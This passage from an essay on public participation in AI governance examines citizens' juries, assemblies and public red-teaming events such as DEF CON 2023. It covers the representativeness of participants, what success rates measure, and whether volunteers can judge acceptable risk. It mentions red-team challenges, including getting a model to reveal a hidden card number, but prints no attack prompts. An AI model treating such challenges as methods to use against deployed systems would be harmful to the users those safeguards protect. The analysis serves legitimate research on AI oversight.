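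The members met from October 2019 to June 2020, with lawyers to help turn their ideas into legal text. They produced 149 proposals. About a week after they finished, Macron accepted 146 and rejected three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a 4% levy on large dividends, and a new passage in the preamble to the constitution.

Ministers made further changes when they prepared the legislation. For example, the convention had proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The members also wanted Article 1 of the constitution to commit France to protecting the environment and fighting climate change. The two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, and in July 2021 the government abandoned its planned referendum.

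In December 2020, Macron told the online video outlet Brut that a text was not the Bible or the Koran just because 150 citizens had written it. The members met in February 2021 to grade the government's use of their proposals and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

The convention was a success if judged only by its influence. The climate law of August 2021 contained measures based on its work, which puts the convention at the top of the scale, although the government had other reasons to act on climate change. No public red-teaming event has had a comparable result. The members were angry because the law fell short of what Macron had promised them.

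Macron's phrase "without filter" suggested that parliament would see the proposals as the members wrote them. He could promise that much, but not that parliament would pass them, because parliament has its own mandate and may amend whatever it receives. The clearest breach was therefore the changes ministers made before parliament voted. The promise still had some value after Macron broke it, because it was specific and public enough for members and journalists to point to each proposal that had been dropped or weakened. NanoJury UK's sponsors had promised only to reply, so nobody could do the same there.

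Paris has a permanent citizens' assembly. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) says its policies are more durable because citizens and elected politicians draft them together. Politicians who have helped write a proposal have less reason to weaken it later. But they may discourage an unwelcome idea while the citizens are still discussing it, and that influence would not appear in a list of rejected proposals.

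### Which proposals governments adopt

Governments often accept some of participants' proposals and reject the rest. They are cherry-picking if they systematically choose proposals that are easy to carry out or close to what they already wanted. Cherry-picking is difficult to prove from a single case, because a rejected proposal may have been a bad one.

Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, looked for a pattern in what happened to hundreds of proposals from 39 participation exercises that local authorities ran in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. The exercises included participatory budgets, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations. These differ from juries in how they recruit people and what they ask of them, but in both cases the authority decides which proposals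 to adopt.

The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each exercise, choosing at random when there were more. They used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what the authority had done three to seven years later. A promise to act did not count. They left out cases where key informants contradicted each other, which left 571 proposals. The authorities fully carried out about 36% of these, carried out about 32% partially or in a modified form, and rejected or abandoned about 32%. They fully carried out all the sampled proposals from only four exercises, and none from three others.

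Font and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how various factors affected a proposal's chance of being carried out in full:

| Factor | Chance of full implementation | Chance in the opposite case |
|---|---|---|
| Both politicians and officials strongly supported the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal was cheap rather than expensive | 49% | 24% |
| Money was available from outside the authority | 49% | 31% |
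| The proposal did not challenge existing policy | 42% | 26% |
| The exercise had facilitators, outside consultants and good information, rather than none of these | 45% | 24% |
| The exercise was a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

The study concludes that authorities cherry-pick proposals. Proposals did much worse when they challenged existing policy or lacked strong support from the people in charge. This is stronger evidence of cherry-picking than rejections over cost, since any responsible council has to consider what it can afford. A town's size, wealth and previous experience of participation made no significant difference.

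A well-run exercise raised the chances by about 20 percentage points. Good information and skilled facilitators may have helped participants produce better proposals. An authority willing to pay for these may also have been more committed from the start. Similarly, participatory budgets probably did well because the authority has usually set the money aside before anyone proposes anything.

The finding about internal support implies that an exercise could have a high share of its proposals adopted and still have very little influence, because a council might have carried out popular, cheap proposals anyway. Font and colleagues are careful to say that they tracked the "fate" of proposals, not their net effect on policy.

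The effect of support may also be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers relied partly on interviews held years later, and officials may have been more likely to remember supporting a proposal that had gone ahead. Even so, the pattern fits the British and French cases. Adrian Butt welcomed a verdict on nanotechnology that hardly affected government policy. The three proposals Macron immediately refused included a levy on dividends, which conflicted with his policy of cutting taxes on investors. The ICO readily adopted the principle of context, which the practitioners also wanted.

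### Panels and consultations on AI

Data Justice Lab (2022) notes that organisers in Britain and elsewhere have increasingly used mini-publics to discuss data and AI. Few have been about the most powerful models. The People's Panel on AI came closer than most because it took place in November 2023, in the same week as the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a panel of 12 members of the public chosen by the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people by lot. The panel members attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, questioned experts and followed news from the summit. The government did not commission the panel. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, organised it with support from the Mozilla Foundation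 and others.

*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. The panel presented its recommendations on November 3, the day after the summit ended, so members could comment on the summit's results but could not have affected what governments agreed there. The panel risked having little influence, much like a British lay panel on plant biotechnology in 1994, which had no decision to influence.

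The panel did contribute to later work. In the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*, a researcher who presented a review of evidence in Parliament says that it "benefited enormously" from the panel's input. This effect falls under knowledge and debate. The panel's members had been asked to advise government, industry, civil society and academia together, so none of these groups had a particular duty to respond.

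In Canada, the Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression dealt with online platforms and the algorithms that run them. Barry and colleagues list the assemblies' recommendations, which included a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson and more transparency about automated decisions, but do not report an official response. In 2024 the Canadian government introduced a bill that would have created a digital safety commission and a digital safety ombudsperson. The bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended parliament in January 2025. It resembles the assemblies' recommendations, but experts had been recommending a regulator too, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the assemblies influenced the bill.

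Some juries on AI are held mainly to test the method. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes one in Brussels, where residents considered whether an AI system should distribute electricity during brownouts, when there is not enough power for everyone. The researchers used speculative fiction and AI tools to aid the discussion, and wanted to know whether a jury could be an alternative to ethical principles written by experts. A jury like this may improve later ones without affecting any decision about electricity.

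The most recent large exercise, Engaged California, is a state government programme, not a jury. It was open to every resident, and people chose whether to take part, as they do in public red-teaming events. But it asked participants what they wanted from AI policy, which red-teaming events generally don't.

The state first used the programme after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, when thousands of local people helped produce 19 recommendations for the recovery. Governor Gavin Newsom opened it to the whole state in May 2026 and announced its report on AI on October 13. The governor's press release, published by Newsroom America as *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules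 for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant suggested that companies test models for bias before releasing them. Another wanted the state to compel companies to "open up their black box".

These recommendations are closer to AI safety decisions than anything the ICO's jurors discussed, and they went straight to a government that regulates AI companies. According to the release, they "will help guide policy decisions" and add to the governor's existing policies. One of those policies is SB 53, a transparency law for the most advanced AI models. Newsom signed it in September 2025, eight months before the statewide programme opened, so it can't have resulted from what residents said. Residents' support may make such laws easier to defend, but the state would be cherry-picking if it used only the suggestions that matched its existing plans.

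The report came out less than two months ago, so it is too early to expect a new law. The release includes no deadline for a reply and no commitment to say which suggestions the state will reject. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so most of the decisions the report was meant to guide will fall to a governor who did not ask for it.

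## Who speaks for the public, and whether others accept it

Everyone who took part in Engaged California or in NIST's red-teaming exercise volunteered. According to premise 2 of the argument for public red-teaming, such volunteers can speak for all who bear the risk, including people who never heard of the event. According to premise 5, others then have reason to accept the decision. Researchers can test part of premise 5 by asking people who didn't take part whether they accept a decision more readily when ordinary citizens have had a say in it.

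### Four grounds for speaking for others

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model that might help criminals break into hospital computers. Four people offer to speak for the public: a member of parliament, a patient on a ventilator who could die in such an attack, a security tester who knows how to break into these systems, and a bus driver chosen by lottery.

Voters chose the member of parliament, so she can commit them to a decision they might dislike. The patient can explain what an attack would mean for the people it affects. The tester has the skill to judge whether the danger is real. The company learns little from the bus driver's opinion alone, but if the lottery picks enough people, their combined opinions will be typical of the population's.

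| Ground | Public red-teaming event | Consensus conference | Citizens' jury or assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being typical | Weak: participants volunteer | Partial: organisers pick a varied panel from volunteers | Main ground: a lottery with quotas |
| Being chosen by the public | No | No | No |
| Being affected | Partial: organisers may invite groups they think AI harms | Partial: members will live with the technology | Partial: members will live with the decision |
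| Having relevant skill | Main ground: prizes and places go to people who find flaws | Not required: members question experts | Not required: members hear witnesses |

The public doesn't choose the participants in any of the three practices. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) note in *Scaling Up?* that a lottery creates no formal tie between a mini-public's members and everyone else, and that voters can't hold the members to account. An elected parliament may set up a panel, as Denmark's did through its Board of Technology, but parliament keeps the authority to decide. If Lazar is right that only democratic authorisation gives anyone the right to govern others, neither a juror nor a red-teamer can give a company permission on the public's behalf.

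Being affected by a decision is a strong reason to be heard, but it doesn't settle how many places each group should get. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes how an algorithm at the Global Assembly, an international citizens' assembly on climate change, excluded participants from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness, although these states are among those climate change affects most.

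A worldwide panel chosen by fair lottery will usually leave out small groups, however much they stand to lose. If organisers draw 100 people from the world's 8 billion, there is one seat for every 80 million people, and a country of 100,000 has about one chance in 800 of getting a seat. A worldwide panel on an AI model would likewise usually leave out speakers of a language that few people speak, even if the model's worst failures occurred in that language.

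### Selection by interest, then by score

Public red-teaming events select people by interest, and often select again by skill. Kennedy and colleagues made the entry rules for the NIST exercise as permissive as they could and also invited people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers. The 30 highest scorers out of 457, about 7%, went on to the next round.

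Each step made the group less typical of the country. The people who enrolled were presumably more interested in AI than most, and those who advanced were better at making a chatbot give away the ending of a television series. The scoring didn't measure views on how much risk the public should accept, so someone with very sensible views might have scored badly.

Kennedy and colleagues describe the 30 as coming from "a broad spectrum of backgrounds, cultures, and disciplines". A group can be that varied without being typical of any country's population. To show that the 30 were typical, the organisers would have to compare them with the population on age, income, education and attitudes to AI, and the paper includes no such comparison.

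### What a small panel can miss

A random panel can be unrepresentative too, because it is small. If people with a particular disability make up 5% of the population, each random draw has a 95% chance of picking someone without it. A panel of 15 therefore has about a 46% chance (0.95<sup>15</sup>) of including no one with that disability.

| Size of random panel | Nobody from the group | Exactly one person | Two or more |
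|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| 40 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% | 96% |

The last column matters because a single member from a group can't show that people in that group disagree. On a panel of 15, one wheelchair user may end up speaking for every disabled person in the country.

Small panels can also misrepresent the balance of public opinion. Suppose 40% of the population would accept a risk and 60% would not. In a random panel of 15, those who accept it will be in the majority about 21% of the time. With 100 members, that falls to about 2%. Members may change their minds once they hear the evidence, but the panel would still begin its discussion with most members holding the view that most of the public rejects.

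Organisers can reserve places for groups they want to include, but a panel of 15 is too small to cover every combination of traits. Two sexes, three age groups and four regions make 24 combinations. Even if the panel matches the population on each trait separately, all its young members could be women from the capital.

### Why 2,244 volunteers do not solve the problem

The 2023 DEF CON event had 2,244 participants, far more than any of these panels. If organisers had chosen that many people at random, they would almost certainly have included someone from any group that makes up 5% of the population, and could have measured public opinion to within about two percentage points.

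Those figures assume that everyone is equally likely to take part. The DEF CON participants were people at a hacker convention in Las Vegas who were willing to queue, together with students and community groups the organisers had invited. If members of the 5% group had been only a tenth as likely as others to come, about 12 would have taken part, instead of the 112 expected from their share of the population. At an event twice as big, there would have been about 24 among 4,488 people, which is still half of one per cent.

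Self-selection can also skew the opinions represented at an event. If the country is evenly divided on whether a model is too dangerous, and worried people are twice as likely to attend, about two thirds of the participants will be worried whether the event attracts 200 people or 20,000. Adding participants reduces chance error but not the bias in who volunteers. A larger event may even be more misleading, since people tend to trust results from large groups.

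Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, but only for traits that the organisers recorded. The correction would not help if the young women who went to DEF CON had different views about AI from those who stayed away.

### Refusals

Sortition has a milder form of the same problem, because a lottery only produces a list of people to invite. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, gives figures for three well-known cases:

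| Mini-public | Agreed to attend, of those invited | Turned up, of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| G1000, Belgium | 3% | 70% |
| Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, British Columbia | 7% | 63% |
| Civic Forum, Netherlands | 8% | 52% |

For every 1,000 people invited, only about 21 agreed to take part in Belgium, 42 in the Netherlands and 44 in British Columbia, and the organisers did not select everyone who agreed.

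People who accept an invitation to a mini-public differ from those who refuse. Germann reports that mini-publics often have too many men, older people and highly educated people. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose work led to the legalisation of abortion, had too many middle- and upper-class members.

Quotas correct some of this, but they make people's chances of selection unequal. Suppose 500 people accept an invitation to join a panel of 40, and only 20 of them left school at 16. If the quota reserves ten places for early school leavers, each of those 20 has a one in two chance of selection, while each of the other 480 has a one in 16 chance. Ohren and colleagues describe an algorithm that makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow, but it can choose only among people who accepted. Early school leavers who give up several days to discuss AI may think quite differently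 from those who didn't accept.

Someone also has to decide which traits get a quota. Ohren and colleagues point out that organisers often present this choice as technical, although it depends on political judgements about which differences between people matter. Organisers might balance a panel on AI by age and region but overlook how many members work in jobs that AI could replace.

Germann suggests larger panels, better pay, shorter programmes and quotas for people's existing views on the policy. Organisers rarely use such quotas, though those who ran the ICO's juries came close when they matched jurors to a national survey of attitudes. A more drastic option is to fine people who refuse to serve.

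Despite its faults, sortition has two advantages over open sign-up. Invitations reach people who would never have looked for an event about AI. The organisers also know how many people they invited and how many refused, so they can estimate how skewed the panel is. With open sign-up, they have no list of the people who might have come.

### Does a red team need to be typical?

Defenders of public red-teaming can reply that none of this matters, because looking for flaws takes variety and skill. Kennedy and colleagues write that the main aim of red-teaming is "coverage", a full view of the ways a system can do harm. They set up their exercises partly in response to critics who say companies' own teams are too alike to achieve this and tend to look for harms the developer has already named.

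The arithmetic that counts against small panels supports this reply. If only one person in 200 would come across a flaw, perhaps because it appears only in a certain dialect, a random panel of 15 has about a 7% chance of including someone who would find it. A group of 457 has about a 90% chance, provided such people are as common in the group as elsewhere. It doesn't matter that the group as a whole is atypical, because one person is enough to find the flaw.

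Choosing the top scorers also makes sense for this purpose. Their task at the CAMLIS follow-up was to break office software that used generative AI, and 30 people chosen at random would probably have found fewer ways to break it. But high scorers may have succeeded with similar tricks, and picking them would then reduce the variety that the organisers wanted. An organiser could guard against this by keeping some places for people who found flaws that nobody else did.

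This is a good reply, but it supports only the weaker claim that these events produce useful evidence, and it requires giving up premise 2. Participants can show the public an important flaw in an AI system without speaking for the public on what to do about it.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that drawing on a whole country grounds a red team authentically in the norms and values of the places where people will use a system. One volunteer can show that a chatbot insults a regional minority. But to claim that most people in the region would find the answer unacceptable, the organisers would need to know how typical that volunteer is, which raises the sampling problems again.

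### Whether outsiders accept a mini-public's composition

Many people who hear of a decision know little about sampling, so whether a panel persuades them to accept it may not depend on how representative the panel is. Political scientists have tested this for mini-publics, mostly by asking people what they think of an imaginary decision.

One idea is that people trust a mini-public when they see its members as similar to themselves. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites survey evidence that this makes people more supportive of mini-publics and more willing to accept the outcome. In the 2019 survey, 1,018 people in Northern Ireland read about a citizens' assembly on whether the territory should stay in the United Kingdom. They rated how similar the assembly's members were to them at an average of 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.5 for Northern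 Ireland's politicians. Each extra point of similarity to the members went with a rise of a little over half a point, on a similar scale, in willingness to accept the assembly's outcome, even after the researchers allowed for whether people liked that outcome.

This survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first. People who already liked the idea of a citizens' assembly may have been more inclined to say its members were like them.

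Germann tested the effect of a mini-public's composition in an experiment in Ireland in late 2022. The 1,308 participants read about a proposal to pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week and said whether they supported it. They then read one of six randomly assigned accounts of how parliament had decided. In one, parliament decided alone. In the other five, it followed the advice of a mini-public whose membership either matched the population or was skewed in some way.

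Parliament's decision always went against the reader's view. Researchers often design experiments this way because people who get what they want tend to accept a decision no matter how it was made.

A mini-public that matched the population made people rate the process as fairer and made them more willing to accept the decision. Both effects were about 60% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is large for such experiments.

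Even small departures from a perfect match reduced the gains. The gains fell by about half when people who disagreed with the reader had a share of the seats five percentage points above their share of the population, and disappeared when the difference was 20 points. Overrepresenting university graduates also reduced the gains, even among readers who were graduates themselves.

A difference of five points is within the range that organisers commonly achieve, and on a panel of 15 it is less than one person. Chance alone will often produce a bigger difference. In practice, though, few people hear about these differences. Germann notes that the Irish media hardly discussed the class bias of the 2016 to 2018 assembly. Some of the approval that mini-publics enjoy may therefore depend on people not knowing who was on them, which would make it perceived legitimacy without the facts to support it.

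### What happens when decision-makers ignore the advice

Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) count of 55 mini-publics. Governments carried out all the recommendations from about four in ten, some from about five in ten, and none from the remaining one in ten.

In an earlier Irish experiment, Germann and colleagues examined how outsiders react when a mini-public's advice is rejected. The 1,309 participants considered the same basic income proposal, and the final decision again always went against what they wanted. Some read that no mini-public had taken part, some that a mini-public's advice had been followed, and some that parliament or voters in a referendum had overturned it. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

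Van Dijk and Lefevere ran their experiment in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, with 3,102 people in the summer of 2020. Participants read mock newspaper articles about how the Flemish government had spent an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures, and the government had adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government had decided without a citizens' panel. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

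| Experiment | What happened to the advice | Change in perceived fairness | Change in willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland (0 to 10) | Followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Ireland (0 to 10) | Overturned | +0.45 | +0.14, which could be chance |
| Flanders (1 to 7) | Both measures adopted | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Flanders (1 to 7) | Neither measure adopted | −0.64 | −0.53 |

All the changes are relative to a decision made without a mini-public. Following the advice raised fairness by nearly the same share of each scale in the two places, roughly a tenth.

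The experiments found different effects when decision-makers rejected the advice. In Ireland, consulting a mini-public and overruling it did no measurable harm. In Flanders, rejecting the advice made people think worse of the process than if the government had never asked for it, and trust the government slightly less. Even adopting only one of the panel's two measures seemed to leave people a little less satisfied than having no panel. The researchers treat this result as tentative, but it matters because partial adoption is the most common outcome in the OECD's count.

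Differences between the two designs might explain this, though neither experiment can settle the matter. In the Irish experiment, the final decision always went against the respondent's view, so whenever parliament or voters overturned the mini-public's advice, the mini-public had sided with the respondent. That support may have softened the defeat. In Flanders, the government itself had convened the panel and then chosen other measures, which may have looked more like a broken promise.

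Van Dijk and Lefevere also describe an older experiment that isolates the effect of speaking and being ignored. Each participant played a game in which another player divided $20 between the two of them and always kept $17. Some participants could say something before the decision, and others could not. Those who had spoken thought the other player was less fair and were less satisfied with the result than those who could not speak. A company might provoke a similar reaction if it invites the public to test a model and then releases it unchanged without commenting on the findings.

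There are reasons for some caution about these results. The Flemish sample had too many men, older people and graduates, and the Irish one had too few people with little education. About 22% of the Irish respondents could not remember whether a mini-public had taken part, though the findings were similar among those who remembered everything. Most importantly, all the respondents were reacting to a short text about an invented case. A real decision would come with months of argument, and many people would never hear that a mini-public had been involved.

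The Irish experiment also showed that a referendum raised perceived fairness by about 1.5 points, more than a mini-public did even when the mini-public's advice was followed. People seem to prefer having a say themselves to having other citizens speak for them. Mini-publics made a difference only to people with little trust in politicians.

*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, by Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power of their own. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large panel or a large majority behind each recommendation. Many of them would probably think a jury of 15 too small to hold a veto over the release of AI models.

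### The missing experiment on red-teaming

There is no known comparable experiment on public red-teaming, so nobody knows whether such an event makes outsiders more willing to accept a company's decision. The results for mini-publics give mixed hints. If people judge red-teamers as representatives, they may be unimpressed, because volunteers at a hacker convention probably differ from the population by much more than five percentage points. But people may instead judge red-teamers like crash testers, whom nobody expects to resemble the average driver.

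The closest evidence on AI is about who should make the rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between imaginary sets of rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. People chose rules that put safety before innovation 12 percentage points more often than rules that did the opposite. They also preferred government control to self-regulation by technology companies, but only by about three points. The preference for government was clear in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, absent in India and South Africa, and slightly reversed in Brazil.

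So people in this experiment cared more about the purpose of the rules than about who was in charge. A red-teaming event might therefore reassure them mainly as a sign that a company takes safety seriously, whoever the volunteers are. This is a guess, since Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about public participation.

Giving reasons for a decision may also affect whether people accept it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) covers people who gave interviews, voted or did both as part of a group decision that used AI. Their willingness to abide by the result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Some rejected decisions that came without vote counts or counterarguments, and one said that percentages would have made the result more believable. People who did not take part might react differently. Still, these findings suggest that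 a duty to respond could soften the backlash that Van Dijk and Lefevere observed. Their experiment did not test this, because its articles varied only what the government adopted.

An experiment on red-teaming could follow the Irish design. Researchers would ask people whether a company should release a model, then tell them that it had done the opposite of what they wanted. Some would read that only the company's staff had tested the model, and others that paid experts, public volunteers or a citizens' jury had been involved. The researchers would also vary whether the company acted on what it heard. Half the respondents should be told exactly what the volunteers had the power to change. If acceptance were much lower in that half, the event would have been winning people over because they misunderstood how much power the volunteers had.

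## Finding flaws and judging acceptable risk

Outsiders might accept a company's decision more readily if they knew that volunteers had tested the model. Whether they should depends on what the volunteers could find out.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a volunteer gets it to recommend a fatal dose of a common painkiller. The company now knows that the chatbot can fail, but not how many patients would get such advice in a year or how many would follow it. Even if it knew, someone would still have to decide whether to accept that risk for the sake of the people the chatbot helps, some of whom can't easily see a doctor.

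| Question | What would answer it | What a red-teaming event contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system fail? | One failure that others can reproduce | An answer, if someone finds a failure |
| How often and how badly does it fail in use? | Records of ordinary use and of the harm that followed | Examples of failures to look for |
| Is that acceptable, given the benefits? | A judgement about what is worth risking | Nothing, unless the organisers ask for that judgement |

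Volunteers can prove that a system has flaws, but finding none doesn't prove it is safe, because they may not have tried the right thing. James Anderson made this point in 1972 about "tiger teams", an early name for people who attacked computer systems to test them. Singh and colleagues cite his conclusion that when such a team finds nothing, the system's security is unknown. One of their interviewees compared red-teaming to a rapid test for COVID-19, where a positive result is fairly reliable and a negative one is not. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues therefore warn against using red-teaming as a seal of approval.

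### What the 2023 success rates measure

Graders at the 2023 DEF CON event accepted 2,702 results as successful. The failure rate can look high or low depending on which total that number is divided by. The totals below come from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*.

| Compared with | Total | Accepted results as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that participants submitted for grading | 6,384 | 42% |
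| All conversations | 17,469 | 15% |
| Replies from the models (half of all messages) | About 82,000 | 3% |

The 45.39% acceptance rate on the slides implies about 5,950 submissions, about 430 fewer than the slides list. The organisers may have left out ungraded submissions, but they don't explain the difference. Friedler and colleagues, who attended the event, report more than 1,000 submissions for each of the 21 challenges, or at least 21,000 in all, more than three times the organisers' total. Anyone who quotes a success rate from this event should therefore say which count it uses.

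None of these figures measures how often the models failed in ordinary use. Participants submitted a conversation when they believed they had completed a challenge, so the 42% is how often a grader agreed with them. The 15% is the share of conversations that ended in an accepted result when participants were trying to cause a failure or still learning how to. Both figures also depend on the participants' skill. The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%. If everyone had been as good, the acceptance rate for submissions would have been about twice as high with the same models.

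To estimate harm from a success rate, one also needs to know how often people make the attempt. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day. If one in a million seeks instructions for a poison, and 15% of those attempts succeed, the chatbot gives out such instructions once or twice a day. If one in a thousand asks for help with a drug dose, and the chatbot gets 1% of these wrong, it gives bad advice 100 times a day. The dosing errors happen far more often despite their much lower rate, but they may still be the lesser problem, because one successful poisoner could kill many people while most patients would notice a strange dose.

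Ordinary users also run into failures without trying. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could claim the discount after booking. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable. Moffatt asked a plain question and believed the answer, which is the opposite of what a red-teamer does. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users".

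Another interviewee, who audits algorithms, gave the example of an image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman. How much this matters depends partly on how many people ask for pictures of nurses, which testers can't learn by asking for one themselves. The auditor wanted people to first imagine what could go wrong in an evaluation, and researchers to then study what happens once the product is in use.

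A company could estimate the rate of serious failures by checking a random sample of ordinary conversations. If it checks 3,000 and finds no serious failure, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. (At a rate of exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%.) With 10 million conversations a day, a rate below that limit could still mean nearly 10,000 failures daily. A red-teaming event can't support this calculation because participants deliberately choose unusual prompts.

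In the summary reprinted by OODA Loop, the organisers of the 2023 event argue more modestly that collecting data on this scale helps to separate systemic harms from unlikely ones. They have a point, because a bad answer that hundreds of people get in different ways is not a fluke. The data can show how easily a failure occurs when someone looks for it, which helps a developer decide what to investigate first. The developer still has to measure how often the failure happens to people who aren't looking for it.

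### Can experts settle what is acceptable?

Even with perfect measurements, a company would still have to decide which risks to accept. According to premise 1 of the argument for public red-teaming, expertise alone doesn't settle that question. The filters that developers put around their models are a good test of this premise. Developers measure how often a model breaks its safety policy and how often it refuses a harmless request. A stricter filter usually reduces the violations but increases the refusals.

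A strict filter might let through 1% of dangerous chemistry questions and block 5% of harmless ones, while a lenient filter lets through 5% of the dangerous questions and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Engineers can check all four rates. But choosing between the filters means weighing the students and pharmacists who can't get an answer against the chance of helping a poisoner, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

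Economists might object that experts can also work out how much risk is acceptable. They use choices people already make, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work, to estimate how much people value safety. Governments use these estimates to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. An analyst could try the same for AI without asking the public.

That would be better than guessing, but the values in the calculation would still come from the public. The method also works best when the person who takes the risk gets the reward. A roofer's wages reveal little about how much risk hospital patients would accept so that strangers can have a more useful chatbot. And hardly any everyday choices show how much people value avoiding a rare catastrophe. Premise 1 therefore still holds, though expert analysis can narrow the range of reasonable answers.

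Feffer and colleagues distinguish risks with an agreed definition, such as leaking private information, from risks with a disputed one, such as unfairness. An example of the second kind came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Google had been adding terms to users' prompts so that, for example, pictures of chief executives would not all show white men. Some critics agreed with the aim but thought the method was clumsy, while others objected to the aim. Better testing would have caught the problem before the public did, but it could not have settled how a model should portray people.

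### What participants can say with a prompt

Premise 3 is that a public red-teaming event lets participants express their judgement about acceptable risk. Lay people can make such judgements when asked, as the British juries did when they voted on how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. The volunteers at DEF CON in 2023 had no similar vote on acceptable risk.

A nurse might spend her 50-minute slot getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. She may think that the model is too dangerous to release, that the flaw is trivial, or that the company should fix it and carry on. The record of her conversation would be the same in all three cases, so nobody could infer her opinion from it.

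The organisers had also made several judgements for the participants. Michigan Public (2023) describes a board like that of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, on which false claims about a historical political figure were worth 20 points. Participants had no part in setting the points, whether these stood for difficulty or seriousness. One challenge was to show a model "overcorrecting" for a minority group, for instance by adding disclaimers that it didn't add for the majority. Participants who thought the extra care was justified could skip the challenge, but they couldn't score points for disagreeing with it.

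Some people came with their own questions. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* begins with Carlos Moreno, who wanted to see how students in Oklahoma could use chatbots to navigate the state's conflicts over the teaching of history. He was asking whether chatbots are fit for a purpose, and he might have found that they help. To score, he would have had to turn his question into a search for one of the 21 kinds of failure.

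Giving testers a list steers what they look for. A practitioner who favours lists told Singh and colleagues that testers tend to fall back on one even when they are free to look beyond it. Friedler and colleagues go further, saying that fixing the challenges in advance ruled out the discovery of entirely unexpected problems. This slightly overstates the effect, since one challenge asked only for a harmful response obtained by a method that was not on the organisers' handout.

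Open instructions give participants more of a say. In 2022 Anthropic asked paid online workers to make a model behave badly and let them decide what counted as harmful. Another of the interviewees defended this approach, arguing that giving a worker someone else's standard of right and wrong "erases their own values". But with open instructions, testers may all overlook the same danger, and some of Anthropic's workers saved time by using a template to ask for insults, changing only the target and the first letter. More importantly, someone who labels an answer harmful has not said how many such answers would be acceptable.

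The 2024 event at DEF CON dropped the list, but participants still had to test the model against the developer's model card. They could show that the card was wrong or incomplete. A participant who found the card accurate but thought that no one should release such a model could not submit that objection.

Participants also arrive after the developer has chosen the training data and paid for the training. One auditor told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming results might lead to fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, but would not justify the multimillion-dollar cost of training it again. Developers can reply that what volunteers find in one model can help to train the next, which is a fair answer about flaws but doesn't help people who would have preferred a different product, or none.

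Premise 3 is therefore false of these events as organisers usually run them. Organisers could partly fix this by asking each participant at the end whether the company should release the model. But a participant who had spent 50 minutes looking for failures would know little about how often they occur in use, and less about the model's benefits, so the answers would hardly be the informed judgements that the argument requires.

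In 2024 the AI Democracy Projects tried a format that comes closer to judging acceptable risk. State and local election officials and other experts compared five leading models' answers to the same questions about elections, rating them for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. They assessed how serious a bad answer was as well as whether one could occur. The exercise relied on people who know what happens when a voter gets the wrong information, but it did not settle how many wrong answers a company may tolerate.

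### Instrumental and deliberative feedback

Ranjit Singh and several co-authors distinguish between instrumental and deliberative feedback, which helps explain what is missing. With instrumental feedback, a company improves a system by turning what people say into something engineers can use, such as a dataset, a rule or a score. Deliberative feedback is part of public oversight. People discuss what a system is for, who gains from it and who should control it, and use their conclusions to hold those in power to account.

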